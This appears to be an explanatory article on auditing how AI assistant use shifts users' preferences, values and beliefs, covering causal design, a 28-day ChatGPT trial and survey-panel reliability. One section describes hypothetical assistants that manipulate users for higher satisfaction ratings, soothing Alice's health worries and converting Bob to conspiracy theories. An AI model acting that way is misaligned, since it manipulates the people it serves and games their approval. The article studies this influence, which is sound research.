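# Auditing AI assistant users for preference and belief drift

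## What an audit of users has to separate

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that reply in ordinary language to what people type. People consult them about code, spreadsheets, money, health, politics and their marriages. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults report using AI every day. An audit for preference and belief drift studies these users rather than the software. Auditors measure what people want and believe at least twice, some months apart, and try to work out how much of any change the assistant caused.

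Suppose a nurse named Ruth fills in a questionnaire in January and rates the importance of getting ahead in her career at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In July she rates it at 62. In between, she talked to an assistant on most days, often about whether to apply for a senior post in another city. Those conversations could have changed her answer, but so could turning 40, her sister's move abroad or the job cuts her hospital announced during the same six months. The January questionnaire could also have changed it, because it made her think for ten minutes about how much her career mattered to her. To show that the assistant caused the change, the auditors would need to know what she would have answered in July after the same six months without it.

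### Preferences, values, beliefs and drift

A preference is a person's ranking of particular options, as when Ruth would rather take the post in the city than stay. A value is broader. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as goals that hold across situations and matter relative to one another, so giving more weight to achievement means giving less to something else. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) follow him in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, by separating deep guiding principles from shallow preferences that apply only in specific cases. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the hospital will close within five years. Auditors can check a belief against the facts, which they cannot do with a preference.

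Drift is a lasting change in a person's stated preferences, values or beliefs between two measurements, whatever its cause. Assistant-caused drift is the part that would not have happened if the person had used a different assistant or none.

An audit for lasting drift has to exclude shifts that soon fade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 US adults three real requests for advice in which personal ambition conflicted with duties to other people. Participants wrote their advice on each and then completed part of Schwartz's values questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, three quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people reason without recommending anything. The remaining quarter read a fixed AI-written text on the same dilemma. After the conversations,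 answers had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further toward personal goals than in the reading group, on a scale from 1 to 6. One task later, the difference was close to zero.

Rahman and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a person's value hierarchy, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during one judgment. Auditors who took their only follow-up measurement at the end of a chat would have mistaken those priorities for the value hierarchy. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) similarly cautions that a choice participants made right after an interaction may reflect recency. Neither result rules out lasting change from months of use; the typical session in the values experiment took under half an hour.

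Drift is also a neutral term. People often seek advice because they want to change their minds. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that anyone who calls a change harmful must specify the adverse outcome and explain why it is adverse. How large a shift deserves concern is a separate decision, best made before the data are collected.

### The changed rater

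The easiest audit, asking Ruth in July whether the assistant has served her well, cannot settle the question because the assistant may have changed the standards she uses to answer.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a user called Alice. She asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises it more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. She approves of what happened, though she might have found it horrifying when she first asked for help.

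Collecting ratings along the way does not help. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at minus 100, but it converts him, and he then rates every further exposure at plus 100. By the third exposure his ratings add up to a positive total, which makes converting him seem worthwhile. Judging everything by the person's initial views has a different flaw, because people also change their minds for good reasons and a system tied to their first opinions would work against such changes. The paper compares eight such standards and finds a flaw in every one. An auditor can still measure how far Alice moved without deciding whether her earlier or later self is right, as long as the measure does not depend on her approval.

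Data from real use are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 interactions that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or down. An automated classifier flagged interactions with the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions, and these received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average interaction. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's words or judgment, and often showed regret, were rated well below average. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply, so the figures do not prove that users like to be misled. Even so, a thumbs-up cannot be used as evidence that a user's beliefs are intact.

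In the values experiment, seven ratings of the model (trust, likeability and so on) together explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people shifted, which could be due to chance. Ratings may also rise on their own, since participants in every condition of *Tailored to you* found the chatbot more competent and useful as the sessions went on. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) warns that people might not be aware that an assistant has influenced them, so asking them directly is unreliable too.

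Health researchers call the effect of a changed rater "response shift". *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as occurring whenever change in the thing measured does not fully explain the change in the score. The term goes back to a 1979 study of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the course as beneficial. The researchers argued that the course had changed participants' idea of dogmatism.

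The literature describes three routes to such a shift. In recalibration, the person's sense of the scale changes. For example, a patient who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after a kidney stone, because he now knows what a 10 feels like. In reprioritisation, the components of a good life change in importance, and in reconceptualisation, the person redefines the thing being rated. Auditors of values are looking for reprioritisation, but recalibration can change ratings in the same way without any change in values. If months of talk about promotions give Ruth a more extreme picture of ambition, she may rate herself as less ambitious even though she wants the same things as before. One remedy is to have people re-rate their earlier selves by their present standards, but this relies on memory, and people tend to reconstruct the past from a theory of how they must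 have changed.

### A sum of causes

Ruth's rating rose by 12 points. In the simplest accounting, that number is a sum:

observed change = assistant effect + life change + public events + survey reactivity + measurement error

Life change covers what happens to one person. In *Long-term Measurements*, a position paper on studying people who use chatbots over long periods, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observe that goals can change significantly over months as people age, develop and meet new circumstances. Public events, such as an election or a recession, reach many participants at once and can shift the whole sample in one direction. Textbooks classify these causes a little differently. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* uses "history" for a specific event that could have caused the outcome and "maturation" for everything that typically happens in a life over the period.

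Survey reactivity is change in answers or behaviour caused by the questioning itself, like Ruth's ten minutes of reflection in January. Measurement error is random noise. For example, she might have ticked 62 on a Monday and 58 on the Tuesday. Response shift has no separate term in the sum. Because it is systematic, it is counted with whatever changed the person's standards, which may be an illness or the assistant, and not with measurement error.

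The sum is a simplification because the parts can affect one another. A first questionnaire may prime people for what follows, just as a mathematics pretest can make pupils more ready to learn from the lessons. Life changes and assistant use can also influence each other. Li and colleagues note that if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to the assistant because of it, or both.

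Measuring the same people twice, without a comparison group, shows only the total change. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley's classic text, checks 16 study designs against 12 common threats to valid inference. It classes this one, the one-group pretest-posttest design, as "pre-experimental" and the version with a control group as a true experiment.

### Two groups and a subtraction

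For Ruth, the assistant effect is the difference between her answer in July and the answer she would have given that day if she had not used the assistant. Carroll and colleagues define influence by the same comparison, between how a person's preferences evolve with the system and how they would have evolved without it. Nobody can observe both, because Ruth lived through those six months only once, with the assistant. Asking her more questions, or better ones, will not reveal how she would have answered without it.

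Auditors can, however, estimate the average difference across many people. Suppose they recruit a large number of volunteers and let a random draw decide who gets the assistant. Both groups start with a mean career rating of 50. Six months later the users average 56 and the comparison group 54:

(56 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 6 − 4 = 2

The users moved 6 points but would have moved 4 without the assistant, so its estimated effect is 2 points. Rahman and colleagues define their main quantity the same way, as the change in each chatbot group minus the change in the reading group. They needed the subtraction because the reading group also moved.

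Random assignment lets the auditors treat the 4 as change that would have happened anyway. Because people are assigned regardless of whether they are restless, newly divorced or keen on technology, large groups end up with similar proportions of such people. Life changes, public events and the effects of the questionnaire then contribute about equally to both averages, so subtracting one average from the other removes them. Without random assignment, the groups may differ from the start, which LibreTexts' *Threats to Validity* lists as selection bias. Even with random assignment, if users drop out because the assistant annoys them, those who remain no longer match the comparison group.

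Measurement error shrinks as the groups grow, but it does not cancel in this way. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, then with 100 people in each group the 95% confidence interval around the estimate runs from about −2 to 6, so the auditors cannot rule out zero. With 1,600 in each group, it runs from about 1 to 3.

A shift of 2 points is also hard to compare with a shift on another scale, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If January answers have an SD of 20, the effect is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 SD. In the values experiment, the ChatGPT group's extra shift of 0.429 points, divided by an SD of 0.837, is 0.51 SD. The researchers calculated that SD from answers given before the conversations, so the models could not have affected it.

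The estimate is always relative to what the comparison group did. Participants who read the fixed text were also exposed to AI-written material, so the 0.51 measures the effect of conversation compared with reading, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. The conversations also lasted a few minutes longer than the reading, and the design cannot separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time. The estimate is also an average, so a mean effect of 2 may come from everyone moving by 2, or from one user in ten moving by 20 while the rest don't move. Subtracting the comparison group's result also doesn't correct for the assistant changing how its users interpret the scale, because that change affects only the users' answers and is therefore included in the 2.

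An association is a weaker finding that two things go together, such as heavier use of an assistant and greater change in the user. Either could have caused the other, or a third thing could have caused both. A randomised trial can produce both kinds of finding. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial of chatbot use in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to modes of interaction and types of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but because the amount of use was not randomly assigned, this result cannot show that the extra use caused them.

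### Trials, field studies and simulated users

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering evidence over time. Controlled trials isolate a cause because researchers decide who gets which assistant and can pair conversation logs with tested questionnaires at fixed intervals. But some participants drop out, and people who know their conversations are being logged may talk differently. The trials are also short. The paper's examples last three to twelve weeks, less than half of Ruth's six months.

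Field studies follow people who use assistants for their own purposes. They cover far more topics and kinds of user, but they cannot establish causes, and companies hold most of the data. In a study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting interactions became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, close to the release of two new Claude models. The models may have contributed, but users may also have grown more willing to disclose their troubles, or different people may have begun to send feedback. The researchers could not attribute the rise to any single cause.

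In a simulation, language models play the users, so researchers can run conversations that would be unethical to try on people and explore risks that nobody has yet observed. But simulated lives become unrealistic over long stretches, personas built from demographic profiles slide into stereotype, and a simulation cannot reveal a risk that is absent from the model's training data. Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining methods because each has gaps. The methods are not interchangeable for studying drift, because a simulated user has no convictions of its own to lose. Researchers can use simulation to find assistant behaviours worth testing and field data to measure how often those behaviours occur, but they have to study people to measure the size of the effect, preferably by comparing randomly assigned groups.

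## Repeated questions over 28 days of ChatGPT use

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked adults to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days and questioned them before, during and after. The 981 people in the final sample exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to participants' loneliness, social lives and attachment to the chatbot. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2026 an overlapping team used the same trial to find out whether people had become more willing to take personal matters to an AI.

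In this design, called repeated elicitation, the same people answer the same questions at fixed intervals. Suppose the auditors had asked Ruth, the nurse, about her career every month instead of only in January and July. If she had answered 50 in January and about 61 every month after that, they would look for something that happened around the turn of the year. If her answers had risen by 2 points a month, they would look for a slower process. If she had stayed at 50 until June and then answered 62, they would want to ask again in August before calling it drift.

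The extra waves don't replace a comparison group, because a slow rise fits an assistant's influence and a worsening job equally well. Each wave also gives people another chance to drop out, and the repeated questions may themselves change their answers.

### What the researchers assigned and measured

Everyone in the trial used GPT-4o, then a current ChatGPT model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type to ChatGPT or speak with it, and ChatGPT's voice was either neutral and professional or configured to be more expressive and emotionally engaging. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some participants could discuss anything they liked, some received a new personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and the rest received non-personal prompts, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology.

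The study crosses three modes with three kinds of conversation, making nine conditions. This design needs fewer participants because each mode contains a similar mixture of conversations. A researcher comparing typing with speaking can therefore use all 981 people (about 327 per mode, if the groups were equal) instead of the 109 or so in each condition.

The researchers set a minimum of five minutes of use a day and no maximum. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the 28 days. The lightest user averaged 1.01 minutes a day, and the heaviest averaged 27.65, or nearly 13 hours in total. The study therefore could not have detected any effect that takes hours of conversation a day.

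Participants filled in a questionnaire at the start, three weekly ones and a final one in the fourth week. They covered four outcomes:

| Outcome | Scale | What a higher score means | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Stronger feelings of loneliness and isolation | At the start |
| Socialisation | 0 to 5 | More contact with family, friends and other people | At the start |
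| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | More distress at being without the chatbot, and a stronger sense of needing it | After one week of use |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | More excessive or compulsive use, with harm to the rest of life | After one week of use |

Dependence and problematic use were first measured after one week, so an analysis could miss earlier changes. If the engaging voice raised dependence by 0.3 points in the first week and by another 0.1 over the next three, an analyst who used the one-week score as the baseline would find a rise of 0.1 and miss three quarters of the effect.

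None of the four is a value or a belief in the sense relevant to a drift audit. Loneliness is a feeling, and socialisation is mostly behaviour. Dependence comes closest, because a person who feels she needs the chatbot has in part come to want something she did not want before.

### No clear effect of the assigned conditions

In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of mode or kind of conversation on loneliness or socialisation. The closest results to an effect were for participants with personal prompts, who ended up slightly less dependent (coefficient −0.09, p = 0.05) and with slightly less problematic use (−0.04, p = 0.04) than those in open-ended conversations. Neither result remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

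They had good reason to correct for multiple tests, because they ran 16. They compared two voices with typing, and two kinds of prompt with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several effects that the revision no longer supports. In it, Fang and colleagues wrote that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and that personal prompts made people slightly lonelier. A summary by OpenAI presents similar findings, including better well-being among people who used voice briefly. These estimates compared participants who had spent equal time with the chatbot, which was not a fair comparison because the assigned mode itself changed how long people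 talked. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while those who used the engaging voice averaged 6.16.

A participant who averaged six minutes of typing was keener than most typists, while one who averaged six minutes with the engaging voice was ordinary for that group. If keen users tend to be lonelier, typing will look worse than speaking at equal minutes even if the mode had no effect. To keep the benefit of random assignment, an auditor has to compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to another, regardless of what they did afterwards.

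A non-significant result does not mean that the effect was zero. With 327 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.22 SD from final scores alone. Adjusting for starting scores makes smaller differences detectable, especially in loneliness, which hardly changes in a month. The starting loneliness score predicted the final one with a coefficient of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the differences between people carried over in full. The trial therefore gives fair evidence against large differences in loneliness between the conditions, but weaker evidence about small ones. It gives little evidence about dependence in the first week.

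### Why longer use does not show cause

People who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), the companion paper by Phang and colleagues, similarly reports that the heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and socialised less, both in the trial and in data from ordinary ChatGPT users.

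This is only an association, because participants were randomly assigned a mode and a kind of conversation but chose how many minutes to add to the required five. Those who added more may have had more free time, fewer friends nearby or a stronger tendency to become attached. The researchers adjusted for starting scores, age and gender, but could not adjust for differences they did not measure.

Adjusting for the starting score also doesn't account for events during the month. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants go through a break-up in the second week. They each become half a point lonelier and, because their evenings are now empty, talk to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day instead of 5. The other 900 don't change in loneliness or use. At the end of the month, the heavy users are half a point lonelier than light users who started with the same score, although ChatGPT hasn't affected anyone's loneliness.

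Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a 12-month study that surveyed 2,149 adults in four waves. People who felt more isolated at one wave tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and people whose use had risen tended to report more isolation afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, only the path from feeling disconnected to later use was significant. Unlike a single survey, repeated waves show which change came first, but a common cause could still explain both. For example, a long illness could lead someone to use a chatbot and later weaken her friendships. Fewer than half of the participants (979) completed all four waves.

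Two of the outcome scales also measure something close to heavy use itself. The problematic-use scale covers excessive and compulsive use, and the dependence scale covers how much a person needs the chatbot. This is part of why someone who talks to it for 25 minutes a day will tend to score higher on both.

Cathy Mengying Fang, the trial's first author, made the same point about cause when the results came out. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, she said the researchers were wary of readers treating the finding as proof that more use is harmful. To test that claim, researchers would have to randomise how much people use ChatGPT. They could ask one group to use it for 5 minutes a day and another for 30, then compare everyone by assigned group, including people who ignored the request.

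### Who people would take a personal matter to

At the start and on day 28, participants also answered whom they would choose to talk to in each of seven situations, a question much closer to the subject of an audit. Shi, Fang and colleagues analysed one of these situations, venting or talking about personal issues, in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and they could tick more than one. The researchers merged the two human options.

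Over the month, the share who ticked the chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who ticked a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Both changes were significant, with effect sizes of 0.12 and −0.12, calculated by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of individual changes. If the standard deviation of the starting answers is used instead, each shift is about 0.15 SD.

More participants changed their answers than the net figure shows. The reported test statistic implies that about 17% ticked the chatbot at the end but not at the start, while about 11% did the opposite. Three quarters still ticked a human on day 28. Participants could tick both, so a new tick for the chatbot may mean that someone had added an option without ranking it above a friend.

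An overall change from before to after is the sum of causes described earlier, with the assistant as only one of them. The random assignment of conversations gives firmer evidence:

| Assigned conversation | Chose AI: start | Chose AI: day 28 | Change (points) | Chose a human: start | Chose a human: day 28 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% | 72.3% | −10.3 |
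| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% | 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% | 81.6% | −1.5 |

Subtracting the non-personal group's change from the personal group's gives the effect of one kind of conversation compared with the other:

11.6 − (−1.2) = 12.8 points toward AI

−10.3 − (−1.5) = −8.8 points for a human

Shi and colleagues also express this contrast as an odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it. On day 28, the odds of choosing AI were 0.432 ÷ 0.568 = 0.76 in the personal group and 0.190 ÷ 0.810 = 0.23 in the non-personal group, a ratio of just over three. After adjustment for starting preference and mode, the ratio was 3.03 (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38). The ratio for the open-ended group compared with the non-personal group was 2.25 (1.55 to 3.25). The odds of choosing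 a human were lower in the personal group than in the non-personal group, with a ratio of 0.56 (0.38 to 0.83). They were also lower in the open-ended group, but that difference was not significant.

According to the paper's abstract, the shift occurred only when conversations turned personal. That summary is slightly too simple, because the open-ended group moved nearly as far toward AI as the personal group did. An automated classifier labelled only 9.6% of the open-ended group's conversations as emotional support, against 43.1% in the personal group and almost none in the non-personal group. A few personal conversations may be enough to cause the shift, or people who chose their own topics may have come to like the chatbot for other reasons and grown more willing to use it for everything. The open-ended group is the most interesting of the three for an auditor, since ordinary users also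 choose what to talk about.

In the table, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI before the month began. Random assignment should make the groups similar, and with about 327 people in each, this 11-point gap is more than three times its standard error. Chance could have produced it, but so could the loss of participants. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded 644 for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey and 102 for missing weekly surveys, among other exclusions. If daily personal prompts led people who disliked confiding in a machine to drop out, those who stayed in that group would have been more open to it from the start.

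Adjusting for starting preference partly addresses the problem. The direction of the change is also reassuring, because a group that starts unusually high by chance tends to score closer to the average next time, and the personal group's score rose instead. But the people who stayed in that group may still have been more likely to warm to AI during the month.

Shi and colleagues also measured how often each of 13 behaviours occurred in the conversations, and 12 of them predicted the answers on day 28. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards, and each additional SD of validation went with nearly double the odds (1.98). Validation, like minutes of use, was not randomly assigned. People who bring more troubles receive more validation, and they may already have been starting to prefer AI. To find out whether validation causes the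 shift, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots that give different amounts of it.

### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

The same paper contains two short experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of preference, to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The human listeners and the chatbot received the same instructions to be supportive. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in one experiment and on Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The final sample across both experiments was 944 people.

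Of the people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The pattern held both for people who had initially wanted an AI and for those who had wanted a human.

The numbers of participants in each group suggest that most of the 25-point gap after the five-minute conversation came from people who expected to prefer a machine, talked to a stranger and changed their minds. Among those who talked to the AI, 67.7% had already chosen it before the conversation, and that share rose by only 2.4 points. Among those who talked to a stranger, 62.2% had chosen the AI beforehand, and that share fell by 16.7 points.

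The wording of the question changed between the two measurements, from "another participant" to a human stranger and from the present experience to a future one, so the split between the two movements is only approximate. The participants' beliefs fit that split well. People who had talked to a stranger rated human partners 1.23 points less judgmental on a 7-point scale than they had expected, and fear of judgment was one of the two strongest predictors of which partner people initially chose. People who had talked to the AI also rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected, but many of them had already wanted an AI, so their preferences had less room to shift toward it.

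The comparison group had an unexpectedly good conversation with a stranger. Because there was no third group that talked to nobody, the experiments cannot separate the chatbot's effect on later choices from the stranger's. They do show that talking to either kind of partner makes people more likely to choose that kind again, at least a few minutes later.

Auditors cannot treat people who chose an assistant as typical of people who are given one. Only participants who had asked for an AI and got one rated the AI conversation better than the human one on every measure. An automated check found that the chatbot's replies were equally empathic whether or not participants had wanted them, so the difference probably lay in how people received the replies. Most everyday users have chosen their assistant, so they will probably rate it higher than volunteers whom auditors assign to it.

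### How one trial gives a null result and a shift

The findings of the two papers on the 28-day trial are compatible. Fang and colleagues asked how people felt and behaved, while Shi and colleagues asked whom people would turn to. Someone can become willing to complain about her boss to a chatbot without feeling more or less lonely. Loneliness is also harder to change than an opinion about whether a chatbot is any good for personal matters. It depends on a person's marriage, friends, health and temperament, and two and a half hours of conversation would have to change some of those, or how she feels about them, before her loneliness score could change. Her opinion of the chatbot can change as soon as she has tried it.

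The two studies also compared different groups. Shi and colleagues compared personal and open-ended conversations with non-personal ones, while the comparisons that came closest to significance in the revised paper by Fang and colleagues were between personal and open-ended conversations. If Shi and colleagues had compared only those two, they would have found changes toward AI of 11.6 and 9.5 points, a difference of 2.1, and might well have reported no effect. The headline rise from 25.4% to 31.9% is not a difference between groups, so it cannot be compared with a null result from a between-group test.

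An auditor planning a similar trial has to decide in advance what to measure and how the two groups' treatment will differ. If the concern is that people will stop confiding in one another, scores on a loneliness scale can stay flat for months while answers to a direct question about confiding change. Even with the right outcome measure, if both groups receive the feature that causes the shift, the difference between them will be near zero however much both have changed.

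That last problem affects the whole trial, because every participant used ChatGPT. In the first analysis, participants on average ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less than at the start. The researchers pointed out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, and that they had no comparison group without a chatbot. For the same reason, the null result for mode and conversation doesn't show whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than not using it. If all nine conditions had raised loneliness by the same amount, the comparisons between them would have shown no difference.

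The preference data are easier to interpret, because the non-personal group serves as a partial control. Its members used the same assistant and answered the same surveys over the same month, and their readiness to choose AI barely changed. The season and the questionnaires therefore probably did not cause the 11.6-point rise in the personal group. But the non-personal group also used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how much of the 12.8-point difference between the groups comes from personal conversations raising readiness to choose AI, and how much from non-personal ones lowering it, relative to using no chatbot. If people without any chatbot would have moved 3 points toward AI that month, simply from reading and hearing about it, then personal conversations added 8.6 points and non-personal ones took away 4.2. If they would not have moved at all, personal conversations added 11.6 points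 and non-personal ones took away 1.2.

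## How much people change without an assistant

The General Social Survey (GSS), a national survey of attitudes and behaviour in the United States, interviewed three separate samples of adults between 2006 and 2014. It interviewed each sample three times, about two years apart. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so the answers show how much people change without such an assistant's influence, and how often they give a different answer without having changed.

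### Settled positions or lasting updates

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used these panels to compare two models of how people answer the same question year after year. In the settled-dispositions model, each person has a fixed position and her answers wobble around it:

answer now = fixed position + temporary influence

In the active-updating model, she starts from her last answer and adds whatever has happened since:

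answer now = previous answer + new influence

If Ruth's hospital announces job cuts just before an interview, her career rating could jump under either model. Under the first, it tends to return to its usual level by the next interview, while under the second it stays at the new level until something else moves it.

Two waves cannot distinguish the models, because both allow the second answer to differ from the first. They do make different predictions about a third answer. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third and the first adds nothing. If people are settled, the first and second answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated this equation for each question:

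predicted wave 3 = α + β × [φ × wave 2 + (1 − φ) × wave 1]

Here φ is the weight on the more recent of the first two answers. A value of 0.5 fits settled positions, and values closer to 1 indicate updating. β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and α is a constant.

For 75 of the 183 items tested, the data favoured fixing φ at 0.5, which means there was no evidence of updating. The other 108 showed some updating, but it was mostly weak. Most of the 183 items had a φ between 0.5 and 0.6.

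One item asks whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second waves. If their views were settled and their answers varied only by chance, about half (129) would have repeated their new answer at the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This is probably a slight undercount, because the 129 would include some people who really changed. If x people changed for good and half of the rest repeated their new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x) ÷ 2 = 147, so x = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. By either count, most of the 257 had not changed their minds for good.

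Lasting change was more common when the subject of the question had changed. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, because the presidency changed hands between two waves. All six questions on gay rights showed updating, in years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Changes in public commitments, such as party membership, also tended to last. The amount of updating differed fairly consistently by age on 22 items, and younger respondents updated more on most of them.

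In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the comparison with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the third. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel. The settled-positions model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%. The rest were inconclusive.

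The 2020 test can't detect a shift shared by the whole sample, which matters for an audit. If everyone moved 5 points toward achievement, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would stay the same. The later paper partly addresses this problem, because it found that a model with no lasting individual change and no movement in the average fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably.

### How unreliable answers imitate drift

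Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than noise. Stability is how well people keep their real positions relative to one another from one survey wave to the next. A value can be perfectly stable even if people's answers about it are unreliable.

Suppose career ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 400) and a reliability of 0.7. Noise then accounts for 30% of the variance, or 120. The difference between two ratings from the same person includes the noise in both, so even if nobody has changed, its variance is 240 and its standard deviation is about 15.5 points. Among 1,000 people whose ambitions had not changed, about 440 would give a second rating at least 12 points away from the first, so Ruth's rise from 50 to 62 would not stand out.

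The average for the 1,000 would barely move, because the rises and falls would cancel. Unreliable answers therefore distort the results most when auditors count the people who changed. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, more than a quarter of participants changed their answer about confiding in a chatbot. They answered that question only twice, so nobody can tell how many had changed their minds and how many had answered carelessly. The assigned groups can still be compared without knowing this.

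The sociologist David Heise proposed a way to separate the two in 1969. Noise weakens every correlation between waves by the same proportion, however far apart they are. Real change accumulates, so it weakens the correlation between the first and third waves more than the correlation between neighbouring ones. If r₁₂ is the correlation between waves 1 and 2, and so on, then:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) ÷ r₁₃

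stability from wave 1 to wave 2 = r₁₂ ÷ reliability

In each of the three invented cases below, neighbouring waves correlate at 0.63, so auditors with only two waves would see the same result in all three.

| r₁₂ and r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability | Stability per interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 | Noisy answers, no real change |
| 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Noise and some real change |
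| 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.63 | Perfect measurement, much real change |

The formula assumes that reliability is the same at every wave, that noise is unrelated across waves, and that people's first position affects their third only through the second. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied it to the 2006–2010 panel and found cases where it fails. For confidence in the executive branch, it gave a reliability of 10, although the maximum is 1. People were rating a different president by the third wave, so their earlier answers hardly predicted their last one. The formula therefore divided by a correlation near zero, which made the result meaningless. An audit question about "your AI assistant" could fail in the same way if the company replaced the model between waves.

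### Regression to the mean

Noise can also move a group's average if auditors select people by their first answer. Suppose the mean career rating is 50 and they choose users who gave 80 in January. Some of these users answered higher than usual that day. With a reliability of 0.7, the group's expected rating in July is 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 71, a drop of 9 points without anyone becoming less ambitious. This is regression to the mean, one of the artifacts that Revelle and Condon attribute to unreliable tests in *Reliability*.

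Matching users with non-users who gave the same first answer can create a false effect too. Suppose users average 60 and non-users average 50, and the auditors compare people from both groups who answered 55. The matched users tended to answer below their real position, and the matched non-users above theirs. By July the matched users would average 56.5 and the matched non-users 53.5, because each set would move back toward its own group's mean. The auditors would find a 3-point difference that the assistant didn't cause.

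The ends of the scale add a further asymmetry, because someone who answers 95 can move up by only 5 points but down by 95. In *The Geometry of Belief Change*, a master's thesis on two-wave surveys, Epstein (2025) argues that such limits shape some of the change that surveys record.

### How stable values are over several years

If nobody's position changes, the correlation between two waves equals the reliability. Hout and Hastings' estimates therefore show how closely answers to a single question should match over two or four years when people stay the same:

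| Type of item | Median reliability | SD of individual changes from noise alone (SD units) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as education | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Beliefs and values | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Attitudes to institutions, spending and policy | 0.66 | 0.83 |

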